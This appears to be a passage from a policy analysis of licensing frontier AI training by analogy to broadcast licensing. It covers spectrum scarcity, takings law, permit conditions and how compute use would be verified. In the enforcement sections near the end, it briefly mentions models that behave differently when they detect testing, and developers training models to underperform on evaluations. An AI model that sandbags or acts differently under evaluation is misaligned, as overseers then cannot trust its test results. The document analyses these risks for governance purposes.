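| Anthropic's draft | Nothing | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None | Win a court order |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Publishing and following a safety framework | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

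## Whether government can treat training as a privilege when developers own the hardware

A training permit would apply to companies that already have what they need to train. Frontier developers use clusters of thousands of advanced chips, which some own and many rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). A broadcaster in 1927 owned its transmitter but also needed a frequency, which Congress had barred anyone from owning. The usual defence of broadcast licensing starts from that difference between the transmitter and the frequency.

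### The scarcity argument

The defence has four steps:

1. Frequencies are scarce. More people want to broadcast than there are frequencies to go round.
2. If two nearby stations use the same frequency at once, listeners can hear neither properly.
3. Somebody therefore has to decide who may broadcast, and only the government can do it.
4. The chosen broadcaster is using a public resource that the government has refused to others, so the government may attach conditions.

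The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). The FCC had decided to refuse licences to stations that tied themselves too closely to a network, and the networks NBC and CBS sued. They argued that the FCC's role was to keep stations from interfering with each other, and that it had no authority over their contracts. Justice Felix Frankfurter replied that there was "a fixed natural limitation" on the number of stations. He recalled the months before the 1927 Act, when almost 200 new stations went on the air and "nobody could be heard". He reasoned that if two applicants for one frequency were equally sound in engineering and finance, the FCC could choose between them only by comparing the service they would offer.

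Frankfurter, though, called the licensing system a proper exercise of Congress's power over commerce and did not derive that power from scarcity. He used scarcity to explain why the FCC could consider more than engineering, and why denying a license did not violate the applicant's right to free speech. Congress can regulate commerce even when nothing is scarce, so an AI permit would not fail merely because chips are unlike frequencies.

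In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Court used scarcity to justify much more government control. The FCC had ordered a radio station to give the writer Fred Cook airtime to answer a personal attack. The Court reasoned that if 100 people want licences and only 10 frequencies are available, 90 must go without, and the 10 who get licences have no better constitutional claim than the rest. The government could therefore make a licensee share its frequency and act as "a proxy or fiduciary" for its community. The Court described the licence as a "temporary privilege".

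### Coase, Hazlett and Feld

In a 1959 article on the FCC, the economist Ronald Coase disputed the argument that government must choose who uses frequencies because they are scarce. Moss and Fein (2003) set out his reasoning in *Radio Regulation Revisited*. Almost everything people use is scarce, and prices usually determine who gets it. If one person grew wheat on a field while another parked cars on it, they would interfere with each other just as two stations on one frequency would. The usual solution is for somebody to own the field. Coase proposed creating similar exclusive rights in frequencies and selling them.

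He also thought regulators had the wrong aim. According to Essential Scholars (2023), he wanted policy to get the most value out of the spectrum, and to manage interference rather than minimise it. Suppose a new station would gain 100,000 listeners but spoil reception for 500 of a neighbouring station's listeners. Under a property system, the new station could pay its neighbour to accept the interference. A regulator concerned mainly with interference might refuse the new station.

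Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, thinks Congress understood the economics well, whereas Coase assumed it had misunderstood them. The *Chicago Tribune* had just won its wavelength case on the basis of prior use, so judges were already building a property system when Congress stopped them. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) described what followed as a "social compact" in which broadcasters accepted public interest commitments in return for free licences. In Hazlett's account, established stations gained protection from newcomers, and politicians gained influence over a powerful medium.

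Moss and Fein accept that lawmakers knew about the property option, but credit them with a more public-spirited motive. Hoover and others feared that a few owners would buy up the airwaves and dominate political debate. Moss and Fein conclude that Congress chose regulation because spectrum was limited and radio was politically powerful, and that a property system would have been enough if either condition had been missing. Their evidence does not rule out Hazlett's motive, since broadcasters could have wanted protection while senators worried about monopoly.

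Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge still defends scarcity as a reason for treating broadcasting differently. Debating Hazlett in the Technology Policy Institute's *The FCC's Public Interest Standard* (2025), he argued that the number of television licences depends on government decisions, and that the government could double it by making channels 3 megahertz wide instead of 6. He contrasted this with gold, where people can respond to a shortage by looking for more or for a substitute. Since the government fixes the supply of licences, Feld thinks it cannot avoid responsibility for who gets a licence and what they do with it.

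Hazlett answered that the distinction makes no technical, economic or legal sense. Many readers now get *The New York Times* on their phones over the airwaves, but nobody proposes to regulate it like a television station. He also called the public interest standard "just permission for regulators to operate as they see fit" and blamed it for holding back cable television for 15 years.

Coase showed that scarcity alone does not require the government to choose who uses each frequency. Feld is still partly right, because somebody must define a frequency right before anyone can buy one. But the government also defines the boundaries of land, and it does not usually claim a say in what landowners grow.

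### Applying the argument to training

Advanced chips, electricity and skilled engineers are scarce in the ordinary way Coase described. Companies buy, rent or hire them, and a company that is outbid is in the same position as any other outbid buyer. Property rights in chips already exist, whereas Coase had to imagine them for frequencies.

The interference argument for broadcast licensing does not apply to AI training. Two developers can train models at the same time in neighbouring buildings without making either model worse. They may push up each other's costs, but neither disrupts the other's work the way interfering stations did in 1926, when radio listeners heard a whistle. Without interference, the government has no need to choose who trains. A developer is more like the owner of a printing press than a broadcaster, and Benjamin (2002), in *The Logic of Scarcity*, thought that courts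 would almost certainly strike down a limit on the number of presses.

The government could create a shortage itself. If Congress capped the total computation used for training, officials would have to divide the allowance among developers, and Feld's argument would begin to apply. But Congress would need some other reason for the cap, because the cap itself would have caused the scarcity.

The fear of concentrated power that Moss and Fein found in the 1920s carries over better to AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. That might justify watching those companies closely, but it is a poor argument for permits, which add another obstacle for new entrants. Smith, who favours licensing, warns that excessive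 burdens could lock in the dominance of a few companies, which is roughly what Hazlett thinks happened in radio.

### Looking for a public resource

If developers use no public frequency, they may use some other public resource that could play the same part in the argument.

Grid capacity is the closest physical match to broadcast spectrum. A region's power lines can carry only so much power, an overload harms everyone connected to them, and utilities and their regulators already decide who may connect and on what terms. But a condition on a grid connection would apply to the data centre, which can run models for customers one week and train a new one the next. A developer could also avoid the condition by building its own power plant. Limited grid capacity justifies rules about connecting large loads, and perhaps a duty to report what they are for, but it gives officials little reason to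 judge the model.

Public funding of research is a weaker basis for treating training as a privilege. The government can attach conditions to its money, and under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 a company that patents a federally funded invention may in some circumstances have to license it to others. But these conditions apply only to those who took the funding, not to a company that read the published results and trained a model with its own money.

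The public's writings and data have more political appeal. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the stock of major AI firms, arguing that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, objected that stock is private property and that seizing half of it is an obvious taking. A permit would be a milder measure, but Sanders's premise gives it weak support. Much of the training data belongs to particular authors and publishers, who can sue for themselves. Training on a text also leaves it available to other developers, so there is nothing to ration. Payment is the natural remedy if the public is owed something for its writings.

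Shared exposure to catastrophe is different because people share a danger, though it does resemble radio interference. A station could spoil reception thousands of miles away, and a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could lead to the deaths of people who had never used it. Coase's remedy of bargaining also works badly here. He acknowledged in 1959 that when many people suffer the harm, as with some pollution, bargaining may be impossible and regulation may be better. A developer cannot negotiate with everyone its model might endanger, and it could not compensate them after a catastrophe. These problems are a good reason to require permission in advance, but that reason does not depend on the developer holding anything that belongs to the public.

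### Licensing dangerous private activity

Federal law requires permission for many things people do with their own property. A drug company owns its tablets and a pesticide maker owns its chemicals, but neither can sell a new product until the government has approved or registered it. Congress imposes these requirements under its commerce power and justifies them by the harm the products could do to other people.

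Nuclear material is the most useful example, because the government once owned it and later gave up ownership but kept requiring licences. In 1946 Congress put fissionable material under government ownership. In 1954 it let companies build and run reactors under licence, but the government kept title to the enriched fuel and leased it to them. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 let companies own enriched uranium and plutonium, but they still needed a licence to possess these materials, as they do today.

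The nuclear statute also has a clause much like the Radio Act's, under which a licence gives no right to the material except as the licence defines it. Its approach to compensation is similar too, requiring officials to pay for the damage if they take back privately owned material in a war or national emergency.

Frontier training has some of the features that justify treating an activity as a privilege. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that any dangerous properties in models will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify. Smith adds that another country could steal a model from an insecure cluster before its developer released it. In both cases, regulators who waited for release would be too late.

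But physicists can measure how dangerous enriched uranium is, and nobody can yet measure the danger of a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research showed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold was a rough way to pick out the next generation of models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold and still beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company, as the government does in banking and insurance, and to decide which companies are covered by a measure such as annual spending on AI research. That would resemble a station licence more than a permit for each run would, though they do not endorse licensing and leave the actual requirements open.

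Relying on danger to justify permits would also narrow the conditions the government could impose. It could easily justify requirements for security, testing and human oversight, but it would struggle to justify an AI version of Red Lion's duty to carry other people's views, which the Court defended by pointing to applicants left without a frequency.

The nuclear precedent doesn't cover an important feature of AI training, which is that developers have already built businesses on the assumption that they can train models without a licence. They would ask for compensation if the government made training a privilege. No company could make that claim about enriched uranium, because there was never an unlicensed private market in it.

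### Whether a permit requirement takes property

Courts find a taking almost automatically when the government seizes or physically occupies property, or when a regulation leaves land with no economic use. For most other regulations, they use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the owners of Grand Central Terminal could not build an office tower above it and received no compensation. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, lists the test's three factors: how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the government's action resembled a classic seizure. Owners rarely win under this test, and *The government took your property without buying it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, complains that courts have made compensation "nearly impossible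 to collect".

Courts would probably assess a refused training permit under the *Penn Central* test for regulatory takings, because the developer's chips would keep much of their value. The developer would still own them and could use them for smaller runs, serve existing models on them or rent them out.

The argument over expectations would be closer. Elon Musk's company xAI has already raised it in a challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) argues that xAI could not reasonably assume that no regulation would follow, because AI regulation was in its infancy when the company invested. But a permit is a much heavier burden than a published summary, and developers could also cite President Trump's June 2026 order, which disclaimed any authority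 for mandatory licensing. That disclaimer described only his own order, however, and made no promise on behalf of Congress. OpenAI would have particular trouble claiming surprise, since Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023.

Courts would weigh the same factors if the government halted a training run already under way. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer could respond that a half-trained model, unlike land, loses value during a delay. No court appears to have decided how much weight that difference deserves.

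Weights are harder to classify. Musser explains that copyright probably does not cover them, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and that patents cover only some AI inventions. Developers mostly rely on trade secrecy. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so weights probably can be too, but xAI's case has not settled whether they are. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the California law because xAI had not shown that the summary would reveal any trade secret. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

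How a government inspects a model's weights also matters, because they are secret. Publishing them would destroy that secrecy, while examining them in confidence might not.

### Whether Congress could demand a waiver

In 1927 broadcasters could not get a licence until they gave up any claim to a frequency based on earlier use. Congress could require something similar from AI developers, and the best support for doing so is the *Monsanto* case. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register its pesticides. The Court held that handing over the data in exchange for the economic advantages of registration could "hardly be called a taking" if the company knew how the agency might use it and the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto did have a claim for data it submitted while the statute guaranteed its secrecy.

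In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court limited that reasoning. Federal officials had required raisin growers to set aside 47 per cent of their crop in one year and 30 per cent in the next to support prices. The government argued that growers accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege* quotes the Court's answer that selling produce across state lines is an ordinary use of property, and that officials cannot treat it as a favour to be "ransomed by the waiver of constitutional protection". Chief Justice Roberts also distinguished raisins, which he called "a healthy snack", from "dangerous pesticides".

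A court would therefore have to decide whether training a frontier model is more like selling pesticides or selling raisins. The developer would argue that it is running software on its own computers, a basic use of property that needed no permission until Congress acted. The government would reply that selling pesticides once needed no permission either. No court has decided this, and the answer would depend mainly on how convincing the evidence of danger was. Congress could strengthen both the permit and the waiver by writing detailed findings on that danger into the statute.

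What the waiver covers also matters. Broadcasters gave up a claim to the frequency and kept their transmitters. AI developers would similarly acknowledge that past training runs and permits give them no right to future ones. Congress could probably require that, because developers would be giving up very little. A waiver of compensation for seized chips or published weights would be much more like the raisin case. Musser reports that scholars disagree about whether the government may require a company to forfeit its rights in information to get a licence. Some think it may, as long as it never promised secrecy. Others call the requirement an unconstitutional condition, meaning one that makes people give up a constitutional right to get a benefit.

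For land-use permits, the Supreme Court asks whether a condition is connected to the reason for requiring the permit and roughly proportionate to the harm. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a physical taking. It used the same idea as in its permit cases to make an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a permit, licence or registration, and gave inspections of nuclear material as an example.

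That exception bears on the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Under a permit system, officials could defend the evaluators' access as a condition of the permit. The Act does not create a training permit, so officials would need another justification, perhaps that a company must clear its models with the government before release. Having evaluators work in a company's building every day also goes well beyond an ordinary inspection, and the Court did not say how much access is reasonable.

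### What the government might have to pay

*Takings Clause*, a summary of the *Horne* ruling, states that compensation is the fair market value at the time of the taking, so a developer that proved a taking would not necessarily recover what it had spent. Officials might stop a billion-dollar run after the developer had spent $600 million, but let it keep the unfinished weights and use its chips for other work. The developer would then have lost time and some computation, and under *Penn Central* it would quite possibly get no compensation.

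An order to delete finished weights would be far riskier for the government, especially if the developer had trained them lawfully before the statute took effect. The developer would compare the order to the seizure of the raisins, and the government would reply that it had only removed a danger and had acquired nothing. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down red cedars that spread a disease to apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value. Musser notes that governments can sometimes take property in an emergency without compensation, and that states have traditionally had more freedom when they protect public health. The developer's claim would be weaker still if it had trained the model without a required permit.

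If the developer wins, the government could owe billions of dollars in compensation. Companies seldom sell frontier weights outright, so appraisers would have to estimate a price from the model's likely earnings. They would also need to know whether to assume that anyone could lawfully use the model. A model that Congress has validly banned may have almost no lawful market value, which would make the compensation small when the developer's loss was greatest. No court appears to have considered that question for model weights.

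Musser advises legislators to create a procedure for compensation claims. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. Musser attributes the ruling to the lack of any way to get compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court had accepted a scheme that sent pesticide companies to arbitration first. Congress is in a safer position than Massachusetts was, because owners can already sue the federal government for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. A takings challenge to a federal permit law is therefore more likely to end in a payment than in an order suspending the law.

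Congress could reduce that payment by requiring a permit before training begins. A developer refused at that point still has its money and chips, and there are no weights to value. If officials wait until the developer applies to release the model, they may have to argue about what the finished model is worth.

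## Licence conditions and how a breach is detected

A permit issued before training has to set terms for work the developer has not yet done, and officials need a way to tell whether the developer is following them. Broadcast licences have set terms for future conduct since 1927. The FCC can check some of these terms with a radio receiver but can hardly check others.

### What a broadcast licence controls

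Technical conditions fix a station's frequency, power, hours and location, often to fine tolerances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Carrier frequency departure tolerances* allows an AM station's carrier, the steady wave that carries the sound, to drift by at most 20 hertz from its assigned frequency, which is 0.002 per cent for a station at 1,000 kilohertz. The Code's *Operating power and mode tolerances* requires most AM stations to keep their power between 90 and 105 per cent of the authorised level, so a 50-kilowatt station may run at 45 to 52.5 kilowatts.

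An AM station's authorised power depends on the area it serves. The eCFR's *Radio Broadcast Services*, the online edition of the FCC's broadcast rules, allows a station serving a wide area up to 50 kilowatts and a local station up to 1 kilowatt. Some stations must drop below 0.25 kilowatts after dark, when AM signals travel much farther.

Structural conditions limit who may own or control a station. Foreigners may hold no more than 20 per cent of a company with a licence or, unless the FCC makes a special ruling, 25 per cent of its parent, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *Articles Posted in Low Power & Class A Television*. Breaches of these conditions can be hard to spot. In July 2020 a broadcaster that already owned one of the top four television stations in Anchorage, Alaska, bought the network affiliation of another and moved the network's programmes to a lower-rated station it also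 owned. No licence changed hands, but the FCC decided that the deal had the same effect as buying a second top-four station, which its rules then barred, and fined the company $518,283, the most the law allowed.

To police ownership, the FCC relies heavily on what stations tell it. They file ownership reports every two years, and at renewal they answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the station has broken any FCC rules during its licence term. Pillsbury points out that this question covers only violations that the FCC or a court has already found, so a station does not have to disclose any others.

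Conduct conditions govern what a station puts on the air. Some are exact, such as the limits on advertising in children's television programmes and the duty to give rival candidates equal opportunities for airtime. The general public interest duty is much looser. According to the FCC's *The Public and Broadcasting* (2019), it requires a station to air programmes that respond to the needs and problems of its community. Every three months, the station lists the programmes it thinks met this requirement.

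In a May 2026 notice, the FCC (2026) reminded stations that a one-word entry in their programme lists is not enough, and that they must give each programme's title, date, time and length. An official can check in minutes whether a station has filed a proper list, but whether the programmes met the community's needs is a matter of opinion, even though anyone could have watched them.

### Changing the conditions during a term

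The FCC can modify any station licence before renewal, temporarily or for the rest of the term, if it judges that the change will promote the public interest (Section 316, *Modification by Commission of station licenses or construction permits; burden of proof*, U.S. Code). It must give the licensee written reasons and at least thirty days to protest, or less if life or property is at risk. If there is a hearing, the FCC bears the burden of proof.

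Courts have read the word "modify" to allow moderate changes but not fundamental ones, as Judge Katsas explained for the D.C. Circuit in *PSSI Global Services, L.L.C. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2020). Moderate changes can still be large. The court had earlier let the FCC move every television station from analogue to digital, because stations would offer viewers essentially the same service afterwards. In *PSSI*, the FCC had cleared satellite operators out of 300 of the 500 megahertz they were using, mostly to make room for 5G phones. Three small operators argued that losing 60 per cent of their spectrum was a fundamental change. The court disagreed, because the remaining 200 megahertz covered their present and likely future needs.

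The new 5G licensees had to pay the satellite industry's moving costs, which the FCC estimated at $3.3 billion to $5.2 billion. They also had to pay up to $9.7 billion to satellite operators for moving early. The three small operators got nothing because they had little or no American business to move.

An AI regulator would need a power like section 316, because a sensible limit on training could be out of date within a year. But it would be harder to say what counts as a moderate change. If a developer's computing allowance fell by 60 per cent, it could keep serving its existing customers, and the government would argue that its service was essentially unchanged. The developer would reply that it could no longer build the better model for which it had sought the permit.

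Thirty days is also a long time in AI training. A developer would finish almost a third of a 100-day run before the new terms took effect. Congress would probably have to use the exception for danger to life much more than the FCC does.

### How agents find a transmitter

Anyone in range with a receiver, including the FCC, can pick up a radio station. If a station strays from its frequency or uses too much power, other stations' listeners may hear interference and complain. The FCC's field agents then drive around with an antenna that shows the signal's direction. They take bearings from several places and look for the point where the bearings cross.

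The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) describes a typical case. In August 2024, after complaints from the public, agents traced an unlicensed station called Manzana FM to a building in the Bronx. The superintendent gave them a phone number for the man who had installed the equipment. He admitted over the phone that he ran the station, and the agents told him he needed a licence.

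In June 2025 FCC agents found the station at a new address, where another superintendent let them in, unplugged the transmitter and began taking down the antenna. In January 2026 the station was broadcasting again from the same building. Agents measured the signal and found it stronger than the rules allow without a licence. In June 2026 the FCC proposed a fine of $25,000, about 22 months after its agents first located the station.

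The agents easily found the transmitter, even after it moved, but they needed phone records, a video on the man's Facebook page and help from the superintendents to identify its owner.

### Why unlicensed stations stay on the air

The man in the Bronx received at least two warnings before the FCC proposed to fine him. Others have received many more. In letters to members of Congress, the FCC (2015) complained that some unlicensed operators ignored its warnings or moved, and that the most determined refused to pay fines and bought cheap replacements online for seized equipment. Each investigation took several agents many hours, often at night and at weekends.

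Congress responded in 2020 with the PIRATE Act, which raised the maximum fine to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, before adjustments for inflation. The act also requires yearly searches in the five areas with the most unlicensed stations, and lets the FCC fine landlords who knowingly allow such stations on their property. According to the FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026), in fiscal year 2025 the FCC imposed six fines totalling about $3.55 million, proposed more fines in ten notices, and sent 28 warnings to property owners and managers.

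More than two thirds of that total was a single fine of $2.39 million on a man in North Miami. He had not paid the fines the FCC imposed on him in 2013 and 2018, according to Radio Online's *FCC Fines North Miami Pirate Radio Operator $2.39 Million*. Three other operators settled that year, agreeing to stop broadcasting and to pay $26,000 between them. They would owe another $969,440 if they broke the agreements.

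The FCC does not publish the share of its fines that it collects. In 2023, a spokesperson told Radio World that the agency would not say whether anyone had paid a particular fine. From January 2021 to the end of 2024, the FCC imposed about $5.5 million in fines on unlicensed broadcasters and did not report collecting any of it, according to Radio World's *Pirate Letters Were Sent to 41 Properties Last Year*.

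The best estimate of the share of fines collected is old and second-hand. DIYmedia's *FCC and Pirates* (2017) reports that Travis LeBlanc, a former head of FCC enforcement, thought the government collected not much more than 10 per cent. Only the Justice Department can sue for an unpaid fine, and LeBlanc said most federal prosecutors' offices would not bother with small ones. The larger fines since 2020 may have changed that, but many of the people who owe them have little money.

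The FCC has had the same trouble collecting fines for faking caller ID. CBO's *S. 594, Anti-Spoofing Penalties Modernization Act of 2021* (2022) found that the FCC had imposed millions of dollars in penalties over five years but collected about $25,000.

With frontier AI, by contrast, a breach would be harder to detect than to penalise. The few frontier developers have known addresses and most are wealthy, so they would either pay a fine or challenge it openly in court. But outsiders could not hear a breach as they can hear an illegal broadcast, so officials would have to find out what was happening inside a private data centre.

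### The arithmetic of a compute limit

A compute limit is easy to write into a permit because, like a cap on transmitting power, it is a single number. Inspectors would need to know how much hardware the usual limit, 10^26 operations, corresponds to.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so assume that it achieves 40 per cent of that speed:

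- One chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 operations a day, or about 3.5 × 10^19.
- A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days.
- A developer that wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster uses about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Nobody can hide a site like that completely, because it needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, and satellite photographs would show the buildings and cooling equipment.

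An inspector who knew that a developer had run 29,000 chips for 100 days would still not know whether it had broken a limit of 10^26 operations. At 30 per cent of full speed, those chips would have performed 7.5 × 10^25 operations, but at 50 per cent they would have performed 1.25 × 10^26 and exceeded the limit. The total also depends on the number format, because many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

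An inspector could also estimate the number of operations from the developer's own records. Training most language models takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The inspector could compare this estimate with the one based on chips and hours, and question the developer if the two disagreed.

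### Who holds the evidence

Four kinds of company would have something to show an inspector, and each would know only part of what happened.

| Company | What it could show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training code, logs and saved copies of the weights | Whether the records are complete |
| Cloud provider | Who rented which chips, for how long, and how much data moved between them | What the customer computed, or did with another provider |
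| Chip maker | Who bought the chips | Resales, smuggling and what the chips are doing now |
| Power company | How much electricity a site used, and when | Whether the chips were training a model or running one, and any power generated on site |

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to test the developer's records. Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, and an inspector would pick a few stretches of it, repeat the computation and check that the results matched the fingerprints. A developer could not easily invent a convincing record after the fact. The method would not reveal chips that the inspector did not know about, so Shavit also proposed that officials track chips from the factory.

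That tracking would be incomplete from the start. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is almost five times the number of chips the 100-day run needs.

A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from within 150 kilometres. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Location checks would help an official confirm that 29,000 chips were in the building named on a permit, but not what the chips were computing.

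The most thorough recent study is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues. They identified six largely independent ways to check whether a country was following rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They thought these could eventually work together, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or properly tested.

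A domestic regulator would have an easier job than treaty inspectors because it could demand records by law, interview employees under oath and prosecute anyone who lied. For the next few years, an American permit system would probably depend more on those powers than on special chips.

It could also use cloud providers and data-centre owners, as the PIRATE Act uses landlords. In the Bronx case, a building superintendent unplugged the transmitter. A cloud provider could likewise report any customer that rented more than a certain number of chips, and cut off any that lacked a permit. A developer that owned its data centre would have no landlord, so officials would need their own access.

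### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

A given amount of training compute produces a better model every year because researchers keep finding more efficient methods, whereas a kilowatt of transmitting power still covers much the same area as it did in 1927.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (plausible range five to fourteen months). The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

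| | Operations needed | Plausible range | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | | 29,000 |
| In one year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 to 5.5 × 10^25 | 10,200 |
| In two years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 0.4 to 3.0 × 10^25 | 3,600 |

If a regulator set a limit of 10^26 operations to stop unlicensed developers from reaching a certain capability, a developer could reach that capability two years later with an eighth of the compute. Cutting a developer's allowance by 60 per cent, the share of spectrum that the small satellite operators lost, would delay it by only about eleven months.

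The estimate covers models released up to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, so it misses much of what developers have since gained by training models to reason. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the improvement depends on scale, and that small models have gained far less than such averages imply. A developer trying to stay under the limit with a small run might therefore fall short of the table's figures.

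Either way, a regulator would need the power to lower the limit. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the new Under Secretary raise the compute threshold by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, which mentions no power to lower it. Raising the threshold would spare ordinary companies as large runs became common, but it would also leave increasingly capable models outside the law.

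### What counts as one run

A compute limit also depends on everyone agreeing where a training run begins and ends. That was fairly easy when developers trained a model once on a huge amount of text and then made small adjustments.

Reinforcement learning has made training runs harder to detect. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work chips do when a model answers customers. An inspector using power bills or rental records could have great difficulty telling training from customer use. The developer can also keep training the model for months after its release, so the run may have no obvious end.

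The July FRONTIER Act's rule on later fine-tuning would have dealt with part of this, but it would have covered only substantial changes, and the Under Secretary would have had 180 days to define "substantial". That definition would have given developers a reason to make many changes that each fell just below the threshold, much as a station might run at 104 per cent of its authorised power.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples compiled with R1. The version with 7 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at competition mathematics. If each example ran to 5,000 tokens, training this version on them once would have taken about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, roughly one six-hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold,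 not counting the training of the model DeepSeek started from.

A statute could count the stronger model's training towards the smaller one's total, but thousands of small models, some of them made by students, might then need a permit. If the statute did not count it, a company without a permit could get much of the benefit of a licensed run by copying its results.

Developers can also spread a run over several sites. Four data centres with about 7,250 chips each could share the 100-day run, and each would draw only 10 megawatts. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023) reports training fairly small language models on eight separate groups of chips that exchanged 500 times less data than usual, with no loss of quality. If that holds for frontier models, officials would have to add up the work done at sites that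 might belong to different cloud providers in different countries, and only the developer would have the full count.

### Security, testing and human oversight

The other likely conditions concern how a developer works, and most of the evidence for them is on the developer's own computers.

To check whether a licensee keeps its model weights secure, an inspector could review who has permission to copy them, read the access logs and hire experts to attempt a break-in. The cloud provider would have some of the same logs. But a theft might still go undetected, because copying the weights leaves the original in place and may not be recorded. Theft by an employee with legitimate access would be even harder to detect.

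Some security rules can be as exact as a limit on transmitting power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could send out over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. If the permit limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than nine days, which might give someone time to notice. An inspector could test that limit in an afternoon. Anthropic adopted controls of this general kind in 2025.

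**Required evaluations.** Officials can easily establish that a developer ran a test, and an outside auditor with access to the model can run it again. Under the July FRONTIER Act, auditors of the largest developers could have asked for unredacted records at any time. The auditor would need to confirm that it had the right model, since a developer could supply an earlier version or one with fewer tools. It would also have to decide whether the testers had tried hard enough, because a model that fails to help with a cyberattack after ten simple requests might succeed after a week of skilled work. A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

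**Human oversight.** The developer holds nearly all the evidence, including the approval records, the staff lists, and the settings that determine what its AI agents may do alone. Even complete records could prove very little. An engineer who approves 2,000 changes by AI agents in an eight-hour day, for example, has about 14 seconds for each. A permit could require a named person to approve any job above a certain size. An inspector could check that the person had approved it, but would find it much harder to establish whether they had understood it.

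To enforce the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth, an inspector would compare the scores of successive models on agreed tests, using results from the developer or an outside evaluator. The developer could avoid detection by keeping a stronger model to itself or by training one to do badly on those tests.

Even an honest developer would have trouble complying with a limit on capability, because it cannot be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it. A broadcaster, by contrast, knows how much power its transmitter will use before switching it on. The developer could pause to test the model at regular intervals and stop if the scores rose too fast, but by then it might already have the model that the limit was supposed to prevent.

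### From a frequency limit to the public interest duty

A frequency limit is easy to enforce for two reasons. The rule is exact, and people outside the station can observe the breach. The public interest duty meets only the second requirement: everyone can watch the programmes, but nobody can say precisely when a station has failed. For AI training, outsiders can observe very little, so the wording of a condition matters even more. From most to least like a frequency limit, the conditions come out roughly as follows:

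1. **Compute.** The rule is a number, and the chips, buildings and electricity leave evidence with several companies. It would be closer still to a frequency limit if the permit named the site and the number of chips instead of the total operations, because officials can count chips without knowing how efficiently they ran.
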